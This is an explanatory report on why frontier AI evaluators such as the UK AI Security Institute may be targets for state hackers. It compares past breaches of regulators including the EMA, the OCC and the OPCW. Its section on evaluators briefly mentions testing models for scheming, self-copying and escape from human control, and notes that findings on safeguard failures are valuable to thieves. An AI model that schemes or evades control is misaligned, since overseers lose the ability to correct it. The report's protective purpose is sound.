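# AI safety institutes and third-party evaluators as indirect targets for state hackers

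## Who tests frontier AI models before release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the leading edge of the technology. The developers of these models are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies. Before releasing a new model, they try to find out whether it could be misused, for example to break into a computer network or talk someone through making a biological weapon, and whether its filters prevent such misuse. This is called pre-release testing. Developers do much of it themselves and give some of it to outsiders. An evaluator is any organisation other than the developer that tests a model, whether a government body, a company or a non-profit.

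Evaluators get access to a model before the public does, and the developer may also give them documents about how it built and protected the model. Testing then produces more sensitive material, called capability findings, which show what a model can do, including dangerous abilities, and how its safeguards fail. Some of these findings are published. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, reports that AI models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. A spy would prefer results that name the model and describe the method that worked, which may remain in the evaluator's files.

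### Why developers let outsiders in

Outside testers are needed mostly because a company's assessment of its own product has limited value. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the pace of the work and commercial pressure leave developers open to blind spots, whatever their intentions. It also cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which says outside assessors can confirm that the developer's own tests are sound, challenge its safety claims with independent methods, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. This last role probably explains part of the appeal of government testers, who can bring in national security specialists whom a software company would struggle to hire.

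Better access should also make tests more accurate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who sees more of a model is less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. Governments and customers then have more reason to believe the result. In practice, outside evaluators often get little access. Charnock and colleagues note that two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest testing periods they describe last more than 20 working days.

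### The evaluators and what they test

Britain moved first among governments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its researchers study how much a model helps with cyberattacks and with dangerous chemistry and biology, how well safeguards resist misuse, whether a model behaves as its makers intended, whether it could copy itself or escape human control, and how far it can sway people's views. AISI also says it has "privileged access" to the "development approaches" of the companies it works with, so it learns about more than the models themselves.

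AISI assessed 30 models from 2023 to 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The latest official count, which DSIT (2026) gave Parliament in July 2026, is "more than 30". The total must have grown since the accounting year closed in March, because the institute has gone on to test newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was renamed in 2026. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and since 2025 its mandate has centred on national security, including hidden weaknesses in the AI systems of rival countries. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, it gets $10 million a year,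 about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior people there. It is therefore harder than it was in the spring to tell who can read the centre's unpublished results.

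Although the centre is small, it has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with AISI's, since one model can go through several evaluations.

Unlike the other two governments' testers, the European Union's AI Office has an enforcement role. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. It tests models, or has others test them, to check that developers are obeying the law and to investigate Europe-wide risks.

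Private evaluators also test frontier models. METR measures how much substantial, general-purpose work a model can do. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its makers did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Hurel and colleagues describe these and a few others as a nascent field.

### Which access is voluntary

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot compel a company to share a model. Changing that would take legislation. DSIT reports access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI has announced several partnerships, including a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards and a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

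Events in September 2026 showed how fragile these arrangements are. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The White House dropped the request after 17 days. Only the Telegraph initially reported the reversal, and *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) included no confirmation from the White House or either company. AISI was still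 publishing new findings from its pre-release tests in early December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

American testing rests on agreements too. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs with CAISI in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers US government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government may take part, so many people outside CAISI can have access to a model that a developer provides for testing.

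On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The voluntary scheme would let national security agencies see the most cyber-capable systems early, but it gives them no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By August, officials had finished a framework for the hacking tests, which is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). They had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

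The latest addition is the White House accord of 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In early December the companies agreed to dates, including a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If the companies keep it, more outside organisations will soon learn how frontier developers work.

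Europe is a partial exception because the AI Act obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Act does not require developers to obtain a licence before release. The more detailed expectations about outside testers come from the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the term.

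### What an evaluator can reach

Some vocabulary matters here, because "access to a model" can mean very different things to a thief.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run or alter the model without the developer's help. Most evaluators never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet to a copy on the developer's machines, and log in with credentials such as passwords, keys or tokens. Someone who stole those credentials could use the model until the credentials stopped working, but would not have a copy of it. The thief might still train another model on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, but that takes a great many outputs and the developer may notice.

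The model that evaluators test may also differ from the one the public eventually gets. A safeguards-off model is a test version in which the developer has reduced or removed the refusals and misuse filters, so that testers can measure what the model can do without them. NIST says developers "frequently" provide such versions to the US centre.

The Code of Practice had asked for appropriate access, but no common scale existed for describing it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed one with three overall levels, after looking separately at access to the model, information about the model and time to work on it.

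| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs only | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some of the internals | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: everything | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that hangs on the test results |

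Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will help attack a power company. At AL1, the evaluator types the request and reads the reply, sometimes along with the model's reasoning text. At AL2, the evaluator might also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word, and so could notice that a model that refused had nearly complied. At AL3, the evaluator can watch the activations, the numbers passing through the network as it handles the request, and can fine-tune the model, training it a little further to see whether the refusal disappears.

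The scale measures how deeply an evaluator can examine a model, not how much damage a leak would do. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box testers can query a model with its safeguards off, so even shallow access may be worth stealing. Grey-box access can also reveal more than it appears to, since researchers have used log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Hurel and colleagues define white-box access, the top of the scale, as full access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer some white-box tools through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. Two evaluators could therefore both claim deep access when only one holds a copy of the model that hackers could steal.

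### The evaluator as an indirect target

An indirect target is an organisation attacked for its information about, or connection to, someone else. Evaluators fit this description almost by design. Whether they make good targets depends on what the attacker wants.

Whether a tester is easier to steal from than the developer depends on the secret, so it makes sense to consider each one separately. An evaluator that has only sent queries to a model has no weights to steal, so a foreign intelligence service would have to get them from the developer or one of the few testers with a copy. But the evaluator may have written the document that describes which tricks defeat the model's safeguards, and it could well hold a fuller version than the one it gave the developer. If the developer has shared internal papers, every evaluator that received them also has a copy, and a thief can target whichever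 copy is least protected.

Specialists have only begun to study the risk that state hackers will target evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak proprietary information and expect that safeguards from other industries can address most of the risk, but they mainly consider careless or dishonest evaluators. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, include state-sponsored actors and describe the risks of outside access as "poorly mapped". No evaluator has publicly confirmed a theft by a state, so the closest evidence comes from other fields where companies must show their secrets to an examiner. In the best-known case, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency in 2020 and took documents about Covid-19 vaccines that the manufacturers had submitted for approval.

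## The 2020 breach of the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union and recommends which ones to authorise. A company seeking a recommendation has to give EMA information it would never show a competitor, such as laboratory results, trial data and manufacturing details. EMA's scientists then write assessments, put questions to the company and discuss the answers by email. The agency therefore holds its own secrets as well as the applicant's, much as an AI evaluator does.

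In late 2020, files on Covid-19 vaccines were among the most interesting in Europe to a foreign government. According to EMA's *Minutes of the 110th meeting of the Management Board* (2020), the agency was in discussions with companies about 47 vaccines and 173 treatments that December. On 1 December it had started work on two applications for conditional marketing authorisation, which lets a medicine onto the market while its maker finishes some of the studies. It was also running two rolling reviews, in which a company submits data as they arrive, before its application is complete. EMA kept the progress of these assessments confidential, despite heavy press interest.

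### What EMA and the companies disclosed

EMA announced the attack on 9 December 2020 in a four-sentence notice, *Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency*. It said it had opened an investigation with law enforcement and would give no details while that was under way. BioNTech gave more detail the same day in its *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020). It said the intruders had accessed documents on an EMA server from the regulatory submission for the vaccine it had developed with Pfizer. BioNTech added that neither its own systems nor Pfizer's had been breached in connection with the incident, and that it knew of no trial participants who had been identified through the stolen data.

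Five days later, on 14 December, EMA told Moderna about unlawful access to documents from their "pre-submission discussions", according to the company's *Statement on Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency* (2020), issued the same day. The two sides had exchanged these documents before Moderna formally applied, so a company's exposure through its regulator begins before its application. Moderna, too, had found no sign of a breach in its own systems.

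Neither company seems to have discovered the theft itself. A company's security team monitors the company's own network and can't see who reads its files on a regulator's server, so both companies had to wait for EMA to notice the intruders, work out which files they had opened and pass on the news.

EMA hired an outside security firm and at first spoke of "a limited number of documents" belonging to other organisations. On 22 December 2020 it said that the breach had affected only one IT application, which it did not name, and that the perpetrators had mainly sought data on Covid-19 medicines and vaccines. Nolte (2021) described the work behind these updates in *Update on cyberattack*, a presentation to drug companies on 30 June. EMA, the Dutch police, the outside firm and CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for EU institutions, had checked all the logs that the intruders accessed. Every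 document then needed a separate check for trade secrets and personal data. EMA had held a closing meeting with the affected companies on 7 May 2021, five months after the first announcement.

Yarix, an Italian security firm, reported finding more than 33 megabytes of the stolen files on a dark-web forum, and EMA confirmed the leak a day later, on 12 January 2021, according to *Cyberattack*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. On 15 January EMA said the perpetrators had manipulated some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Ten days later it explained that the individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had combined material from different users, made screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added their own titles. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, a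 late-January note by an analyst at the Dutch Ministry of Health, put the leak at about 20 documents and 900 pages, including emails from EMA's top managers, confidential staff reports and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. The Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money thought the documents showed that EMA's staff still had questions about the vaccine in late November and felt heavy pressure from the European Commission to approve it quickly. It could not tell from them whether any question had gone unanswered. The leak seems to have done little harm to public confidence in the Netherlands, where conspiracy theorists shared the story eagerly but willingness to take the vaccine was rising. The analyst thought it too early to rule out an effect, since the hackers had published only part of what they took.

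### How the intruders got in, and how long they stayed

According to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020), the breach came to light because an employee appeared to be logging in at unusual times, and hackers turned out to be using the account. They had got past EMA's two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, but in December 2020 it was still unclear how.

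In March 2021, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published an account of the breach, citing people close to the investigation. CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia with links to NATO, summarises it in *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*. According to this account, the intruders chose particular EMA employees and sent them emails that seemed to come from colleagues, a technique called spearphishing. When employees fell for them, the emails installed malicious software that let the intruders read EMA's email traffic.

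The intruders could already read EMA's email, but logging in to its internal network also required a code from an app on a mobile device. EMA gave each new user a token to link a device to the system so that the app could generate valid codes. In the emails, the intruders found a zip file containing a new user's token, and they used it to link their own device and generate codes. They also hid their IP addresses, which might have revealed where they were connecting from.

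If this is right, the intruders could enrol as the new employee without breaking the verification technology, because EMA had sent the token through a mail system they were already reading. It would also explain why the logins attracted so little attention, because the system received a valid code each time and only the login times looked wrong.

EMA's public updates neither confirm nor contradict the newspaper's account. The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on scale, since de Volkskrant's sources described access to the internal network and EMA referred to a single application. But a single application can hold a lot if staff keep their documents or mail in it, and the leaked screenshots did come from several mailboxes.

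The length of the intrusion is also uncertain. EMA's director, Emer Cooke, told a European Parliament committee on 10 December that the agency had been under attack "over the last couple of weeks", which AFP's *Cyberattack 'won't affect vaccine delivery timeline'* (2020) reported as an attack that "lasted two weeks". De Volkskrant's sources said the intruders had access for more than a month. EMA's *Minutes of the 111th meeting of the Management Board* (2021) date the attack to November, and the agency's published highlights of the same meeting (EMA, 2021) date its detection to early December. An intrusion that began around the start of November would fit all of these accounts except Cooke's remark, if taken literally. She spoke a day after the announcement, when investigators can't have known much, so the longer estimate seems more likely, though only anonymous sources support it directly.

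### Who was responsible

De Volkskrant's sources described two intrusions by different countries. Gizmodo's *Chinese and Russian Hackers Reportedly Stole Vaccine Data from European Drug Regulator*, which relays a Reuters summary of the newspaper's report, says that Chinese spies got in during the first half of 2020 and Russian hackers did so later that year. The two-step verification trick, the month of access and the leaked vaccine documents all relate to the alleged Russian operation.

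Much less is public about the alleged Chinese breach. The hackers reportedly reached EMA through the systems of a German university, which would mean they used one indirect target to reach another. The press summaries don't specify what the hackers took, if anything, and EMA's updates cover only the attack it discovered in December.

Earlier, in December 2020, the Dutch broadcaster NOS cited a source who thought a foreign government was probably responsible, and the German regional broadcasters WDR and BR also reported a targeted attack by a foreign power, according to DutchNews.nl. These reports lend some support to de Volkskrant's, but all the outlets may have relied on the same few sources. Some journalists also suspected Russia because the files had appeared on RuTor, a Russian website. This is weak evidence, because anyone wanting to implicate Russia could have posted them there.

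No government or court appears to have publicly attributed the attack since. Dutch authorities led a criminal investigation, which was still open when Nolte spoke in June 2021 and seems to have produced no public result. EMA's *2021 annual report*, the agency's fullest account of the breach, refers only to "the perpetrators". CCDCOE names Russian and Chinese intelligence as the suspects, but it relies on the newspaper's unnamed sources. Russia and China have routinely denied hacking of this kind.

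State involvement is still the most plausible explanation. The intruders went to a lot of trouble for documents that would be awkward to sell, then released some of them in a form that made the regulator look bad. The Dutch Ministry of Health note similarly argues that money did not seem to be the motive, or at least not the only one, and that discrediting public authorities is a method that suits states. But its analyst also wrote that nobody could yet name the culprit with certainty. As a precedent, the EMA case is a well-documented theft from a regulator, though the claim that a state did it depends on good but anonymous reporting.

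### The attacks on vaccine developers

The evidence about who was attacking the vaccine developers is firmer because governments publicly backed it. On 16 July 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its *Advisory* (2020), a joint warning with Canadian and American agencies about a hacking group known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. The British and Canadian agencies judged that the group was "almost certainly" part of Russia's intelligence services, and the US National Security Agency agreed. The American cybersecurity agency CISA endorsed only the technical details and the advice on defence.

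According to the warning, APT29 had targeted organisations involved in vaccine development in Britain, Canada and the United States throughout 2020. The group was using custom malware called WellMess and WellMail, and was "highly likely" trying to steal information about how the vaccines were being developed and tested. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* adds that the group sent fraudulent emails to collect login credentials, and that American officials thought it wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine work and saw no sign of attempted sabotage. Chemistry World reported that the Kremlin denied any involvement.

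Hackers targeted both vaccine developers and their regulator in 2020, possibly in the same months. De Volkskrant's sources placed the alleged Chinese intrusion at EMA in the first half of the year, when APT29 was already targeting the developers. In November, around the time the later intruders were inside EMA, Microsoft said it had detected Russian and North Korean attempts to steal data from drug companies and vaccine researchers, according to CCDCOE. SecurityWeek also relayed press reports of attempts against Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and AstraZeneca.

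None of this connects APT29 to EMA. The July warning came months before EMA discovered its breach and was about organisations in three other countries. Both campaigns used fraudulent emails, but hackers of all kinds use them.

The attacks are as consistent with intelligence services trying everyone who had vaccine information as with spies turning to the regulator because the companies were too hard to break into. Officials did suggest in July that the attacks on developers had not been hugely successful, as the Alliance for Securing Democracy noted, and the intruders at EMA succeeded. But the officials were describing one group's efforts up to the summer, and other attacks on companies may have worked without anyone finding or announcing them. If the intelligence services were trying everyone, EMA could have been a target simply because it had Pfizer's documents, even if it was no easier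 to break into than Pfizer.

### What the intruders gained

The confirmed losses include documents from the BioNTech and Pfizer submission, papers from Moderna's early discussions with EMA, and internal emails from November about how the agency was assessing the vaccines. The intruders also obtained personal data about staff at EMA and at national drug regulators, according to EMA's March 2021 minutes. The NOS source said the intruders were interested in the approval procedure and in the people involved in vaccine research, so they may have wanted the personal data as well as the vaccine documents.

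De Volkskrant's sources said the alleged Russian hackers cared most about which countries would use the Pfizer vaccine and how much they would buy. EMA did not buy vaccines, but its files might still have helped the hackers, because in late 2020 it was meeting weekly with national regulators, partly to prepare for the rollout. CCDCOE suggests that Russia could have used such information to sell its own vaccines.

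Russia may have had another reason to be interested. By March 2021 EMA was reviewing Sputnik V, the Russian vaccine, and trying to arrange inspections of the sites that made it. Anyone who had read the agency's internal discussion of the Pfizer vaccine would have had a good idea of what worried its examiners and which questions to prepare for. There is no public evidence that Sputnik's makers saw any of the material, but the possibility shows why a regulator's emails can be worth stealing even if the thief has no use for the applicant's formula.

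It is less clear how much the intruders learned about making the vaccines. EMA checked the stolen documents for trade secrets, but Nolte's presentation does not include the results. Even a detailed description of the process would probably not have been enough to copy a vaccine quickly without the right equipment, ingredients and experienced staff.

The breach seems to have posed little risk to patients. Moderna said its submission contained nothing that identified individual participants, and the EU's data protection supervisor told EMA that the risk of anyone re-identifying patients from the stolen data was very low.

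The breach did not delay the vaccines. When it came to light, EMA had planned to decide on the Pfizer vaccine by 29 December and on Moderna's by 12 January. It then brought those dates forward to 21 December and 6 January, according to RAPS's *EMA bumps up Moderna vaccine review*, and both vaccines received authorisation around the turn of the year. The investigation must have taken up staff time during the busiest weeks in the agency's history, but EMA had prioritised Covid-19 work over everything else, so any delay would more likely have affected other medicines. EMA had held cybersecurity insurance since 2019 and recovered everything it spent responding to the attack, according to its annual report. It then invested heavily in its defences and began planning a three-year security improvement programme.

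## Other regulators and inspectorates hacked for what they hold

Since 2013, hackers have broken into not only the EMA but also at least five US government bodies that examine companies or hold their confidential filings, and Russian officers have tried to break into the international chemical weapons inspectorate. The cases vary a lot in what the hackers got and in how confidently anyone can identify them. The longest known intrusion was at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises many of America's largest banks. It also drew the strongest reaction from the companies affected.

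### The US bank regulator's email

In September 2024 the OCC supervised 1,040 banks, which held about two-thirds of the assets of all US banks, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025). Besides their accounts, these banks send the agency reports on their cyber defences, assessments of their vulnerabilities and even the contents of National Security Letters, according to sources in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). These letters are confidential government demands for information that can name the targets of counterterrorism and counterespionage investigations. A foreign intelligence service that obtained them could check whether any of its own people were under suspicion.

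On 11 February 2025, Microsoft, which hosts the OCC's email, warned the agency that a service account, a type used by software rather than a person, was interacting with staff mailboxes in unusual ways. The account had administrator privileges, so whoever controlled it could read other people's mail. The logins came through a commercial VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. In a letter to bank chief executives on 14 April, the OCC (2025) said it had confirmed the intrusion the day after Microsoft's warning and disabled the account. It did not explain how the intruders had gained control of the account.

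Hackers had probably been reading email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for about 21 months. SIFMA's *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), from four financial trade groups, says they probably obtained about 148,000 emails, starting around May 2023. Robertson and colleagues counted more than 100 hacked accounts. The trade groups took their figures from earlier Bloomberg reporting, so these are not independent estimates. The OCC told the banks that it had established the dates and the list of mailboxes, but it didn't publish them.

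On 26 February the OCC announced that a limited number of email accounts were affected, with no indication of "any impact to the financial sector at this time". Six weeks later, on 8 April, it told Congress that it had suffered a major incident and that the emails included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of the banks it supervises. Rodney Hood, its acting head, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any internal findings that staff had missed.

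The OCC's breach shows that a good audit score is fairly weak evidence that an agency's secrets are safe. The Treasury Department's inspector general rated the OCC's security programme at Level 4, the second-highest of five levels, for the 2024 fiscal year, when the intruders were apparently already in its email. In March 2024 an outside firm found no sign of advanced hackers in the OCC's on-premises network, meaning the machines it runs itself. That finding may well have been correct, because the email system ran in Microsoft's cloud and investigators later concluded that the hijacked account existed only there. The firm had therefore checked a network that the intruders weren't using. The OCC earned Level 4 again for fiscal 2025, the year it discovered the breach, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

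Nobody has publicly established who breached the OCC's email, and the OCC has not accused any country. The trade groups discussed the breach alongside attacks by hostile states. The intruders read email quietly for a long time, which looks more like espionage than crime, but criminals could also have used the material, for example to extort banks or plan attacks on them.

### How the banks reacted

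Some banks learned from the press how serious the breach was. Robertson and colleagues reported that the OCC had given the banks the names of some staff whose accounts the hackers had entered, but by mid-April had not told them what kinds of data were missing. The OCC was still reviewing the emails and had not decided whether it needed to alert any particular bank.

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending information to the OCC electronically. Bank of America did too, according to press reports cited by Banking Dive. OCC examiners working inside the banks kept their access, so supervision continued, but less conveniently. Advisers told S&P Global Market Intelligence that paper and flash drives were possible but less efficient alternatives.

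Citigroup did not cut back. Robertson and colleagues pointed out that a consent order, a binding agreement to fix its problems, had put it under tighter OCC oversight than its peers, which may have made it unwise to defy the regulator. A source gave Banking Dive a different reason, saying Citi had not usually emailed classified information to the OCC anyway.

David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, sympathised with the banks' worries but told Bloomberg that their response signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". That may overstate the problem, since the banks were still letting examiners in. The reaction could go further in AI, because banks have to submit to examination, while a developer that lost confidence in a government testing institute could usually stop sending it models.

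In June 2025, SIFMA and the other trade groups asked the Treasury to change how regulators handle data. They wanted banks to be able to keep their most sensitive documents, such as security test results, on their own systems, where examiners could read them under restrictions on downloading, copying and printing. They also wanted regulators to delete the highly sensitive material they already held. They argued that regulators' systems attract hackers because they hold many firms' secrets in one place. They also complained that some OCC examiners had kept asking for sensitive data through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating.

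The groups had other reasons to want this, since they also asked for fewer and narrower examinations in the same letter. They complained that the OCC had responded far more slowly than the 36 hours it allows banks for reporting a serious computer incident. But a bank's 36 hours start when it determines that the incident is serious enough to report. The OCC made the equivalent decision on 7 April and told Congress the next day. The more damaging criticism is that it took almost eight weeks to reach that decision.

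The OCC has since moved towards the banks' position on at least one point. It reported that in the 2026 fiscal year it began aligning its internal security requirements with the programme its examiners use to assess banks. CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2026) describes a related problem at the Federal Reserve, where examiners use a platform called OASIS to document their supervision of the country's largest financial institutions. Inspectors found that users could see more sensitive information than their assignments seemed to justify. A hacker who took over one examiner's account could therefore learn about banks to which that examiner was not assigned.

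### Drug companies' accounts and chemical plants' security plans

The 2013 breach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first looked like an earlier American version of the attack on EMA. On 15 October, during a government shutdown, the FDA detected an intrusion into an online system at its centre for biological products, which include vaccines and blood. About three weeks later, it told users that hackers had taken names, phone numbers, email addresses and passwords. The breach affected at least 14,000 accounts.

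Drug companies feared that the hackers had also reached their confidential applications, and senior Republicans on a House committee claimed that they had, according to The Globe and Mail's *Drug companies fear cyber thieves may have accessed corporate secrets* (2013). The FDA replied that the system held account information for three reporting and registration databases and that companies did not use it to submit applications. The FDA's version seems more likely to be right, because later accounts describe the same limited loss, including Bechtel's *House Committee Slams FDA Handling of Cybersecurity Breach*, which summarises a 2015 report by the same committee's majority staff. Stolen passwords can still open other systems if people reuse them, but there is no good evidence that this breach exposed a drug company's trade secrets.

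The audits that followed were more worrying than the breach. A 2014 government audit found that hackers could still get into the FDA's systems and cause the loss of sensitive information (Gaffney, 2014, *Federal Audit Finds FDA Website, Internal Network Vulnerable to Hackers*). The House staff blamed the agency for not acting forcefully on a web vulnerability that had been a known concern for a decade. They also found that it was running servers its own security auditors would not accredit, and that it had gone more than two years without a permanent chief information officer, as Bechtel reported. In August 2016, Congress's audit office concluded that weak controls were still putting industry and public health data at risk (GAO, 2016). Nobody seems to have publicly identified the hackers.

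A January 2024 breach of an online tool run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, may have exposed information of more obvious use to an attacker. High-risk chemical facilities used the tool to submit surveys of their chemicals, assessments of their vulnerabilities and plans for protecting their sites. The intruder got in through flaws in a remote-access device made by Ivanti, installed a web shell (a hidden program for sending commands to a machine over the internet) and used it several times over two days. CISA spotted suspicious activity on 26 January, three days after the earliest date it gives for the intrusion.

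On 20 June, nearly five months after the discovery, CISA (2024) warned the facilities by letter that the intruder might have accessed all these documents, though it had found no evidence that any data had left the system. Security Affairs reported that CISA also found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the Ivanti device. Journalists had first reported the breach in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*.

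CISA named no culprit. Hackers were using the same Ivanti flaws against many organisations that month, so this intruder may not have been looking for chemical plant data. The data were still there partly because the agency had kept them after it stopped needing them. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* points out that the programme that required the submissions had expired in July 2023, six months before the break-in.

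### Two attacks that governments blamed on states

Attribution is much firmer for the attempt to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that its intelligence service had caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, on 13 April that year, three days after they arrived in the country. They had parked a hire car beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in the boot for breaking into its Wi-Fi. The Netherlands expelled them. Russia denied that they were there to hack anyone.

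The OPCW was then dealing with the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and with an alleged chemical attack in Douma by Russia's ally Syria. The Dutch authorities said the GRU officers had planned to go on to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that analyses samples for the OPCW. So the GRU seems to have been interested in both the OPCW and the laboratory that tests its samples.

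Russia probably wanted to know what the inspectors had found, rather than to steal something like a vaccine formula, because it was a suspect in one case and an ally of the suspect in the other. An AI evaluator could attract similar interest, since rival governments may want to read the US testing centre's unpublished results on models made by their own companies.

In 2024, hackers breached the US Treasury through a vendor's cloud-based remote support service, according to American Banker's *OCC falls victim to major cybersecurity breach*. The vendor, BeyondTrust, told the Treasury on 8 December that the hackers had obtained a key that protected the service. The key let them reach employees' workstations remotely. The Treasury blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers, but China denied the accusation. Robertson and colleagues noted that the hackers got some unclassified documents and access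 to the computer of Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary.

In January 2025 CNN reported, citing unnamed US officials, that the hackers had also breached the office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The office serves CFIUS, an interagency committee that receives confidential details of companies' owners, technology and government contracts when a foreign buyer wants a stake in them. Such files would show a foreign government which technologies worried American officials and which deals they might block. No public account establishes which CFIUS files the hackers read, if any, so the case is better evidence of what state hackers look for than of what companies lost.

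### A theft for profit

Some hackers target regulators for profit. In 2016 hackers exploited a flaw in EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies can send test filings to check that a submission works, and some of these contained real earnings figures that the companies had not yet announced. According to charges the SEC brought in 2019, a Ukrainian hacker took such filings between May and October 2016 and passed them to traders, who made at least $4.1 million by acting on the figures before they became public.

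The SEC found and fixed the flaw in 2016, but only learned in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen information. It told the public the following month. The thieves had to use the figures before the companies published them, and their trades left a record that investigators could match to the filings. By contrast, a spy who reads a bank's vulnerability assessment can wait years to use it and may never do anything that reveals the theft.

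### The cases compared

| Body and date | Way in | Time before detection | Material exposed | Who was blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2013 | Web vulnerability | Two weeks at most | Contact details and passwords for at least 14,000 accounts | Nobody named |
| SEC, 2016 | Flaw in the filing system | Probably months | Unannounced company earnings | A Ukrainian hacker and several traders |
| OPCW, 2018 | Wi-Fi attack from a parked car | Stopped within three days | None known | Russian military intelligence |
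| OCC, 2023–25 | Hijacked administrator-level account | About 21 months | Banks' supervisory information | Nobody officially |
| CISA's chemical tool, 2024 | Flaws in a remote-access device | Up to three days | Possibly plants' security plans | Nobody named |
| Treasury, 2024 | Key stolen from a support vendor | Unclear | Unclassified documents, reportedly also at the investment reviewers' office | Chinese state-sponsored hackers |

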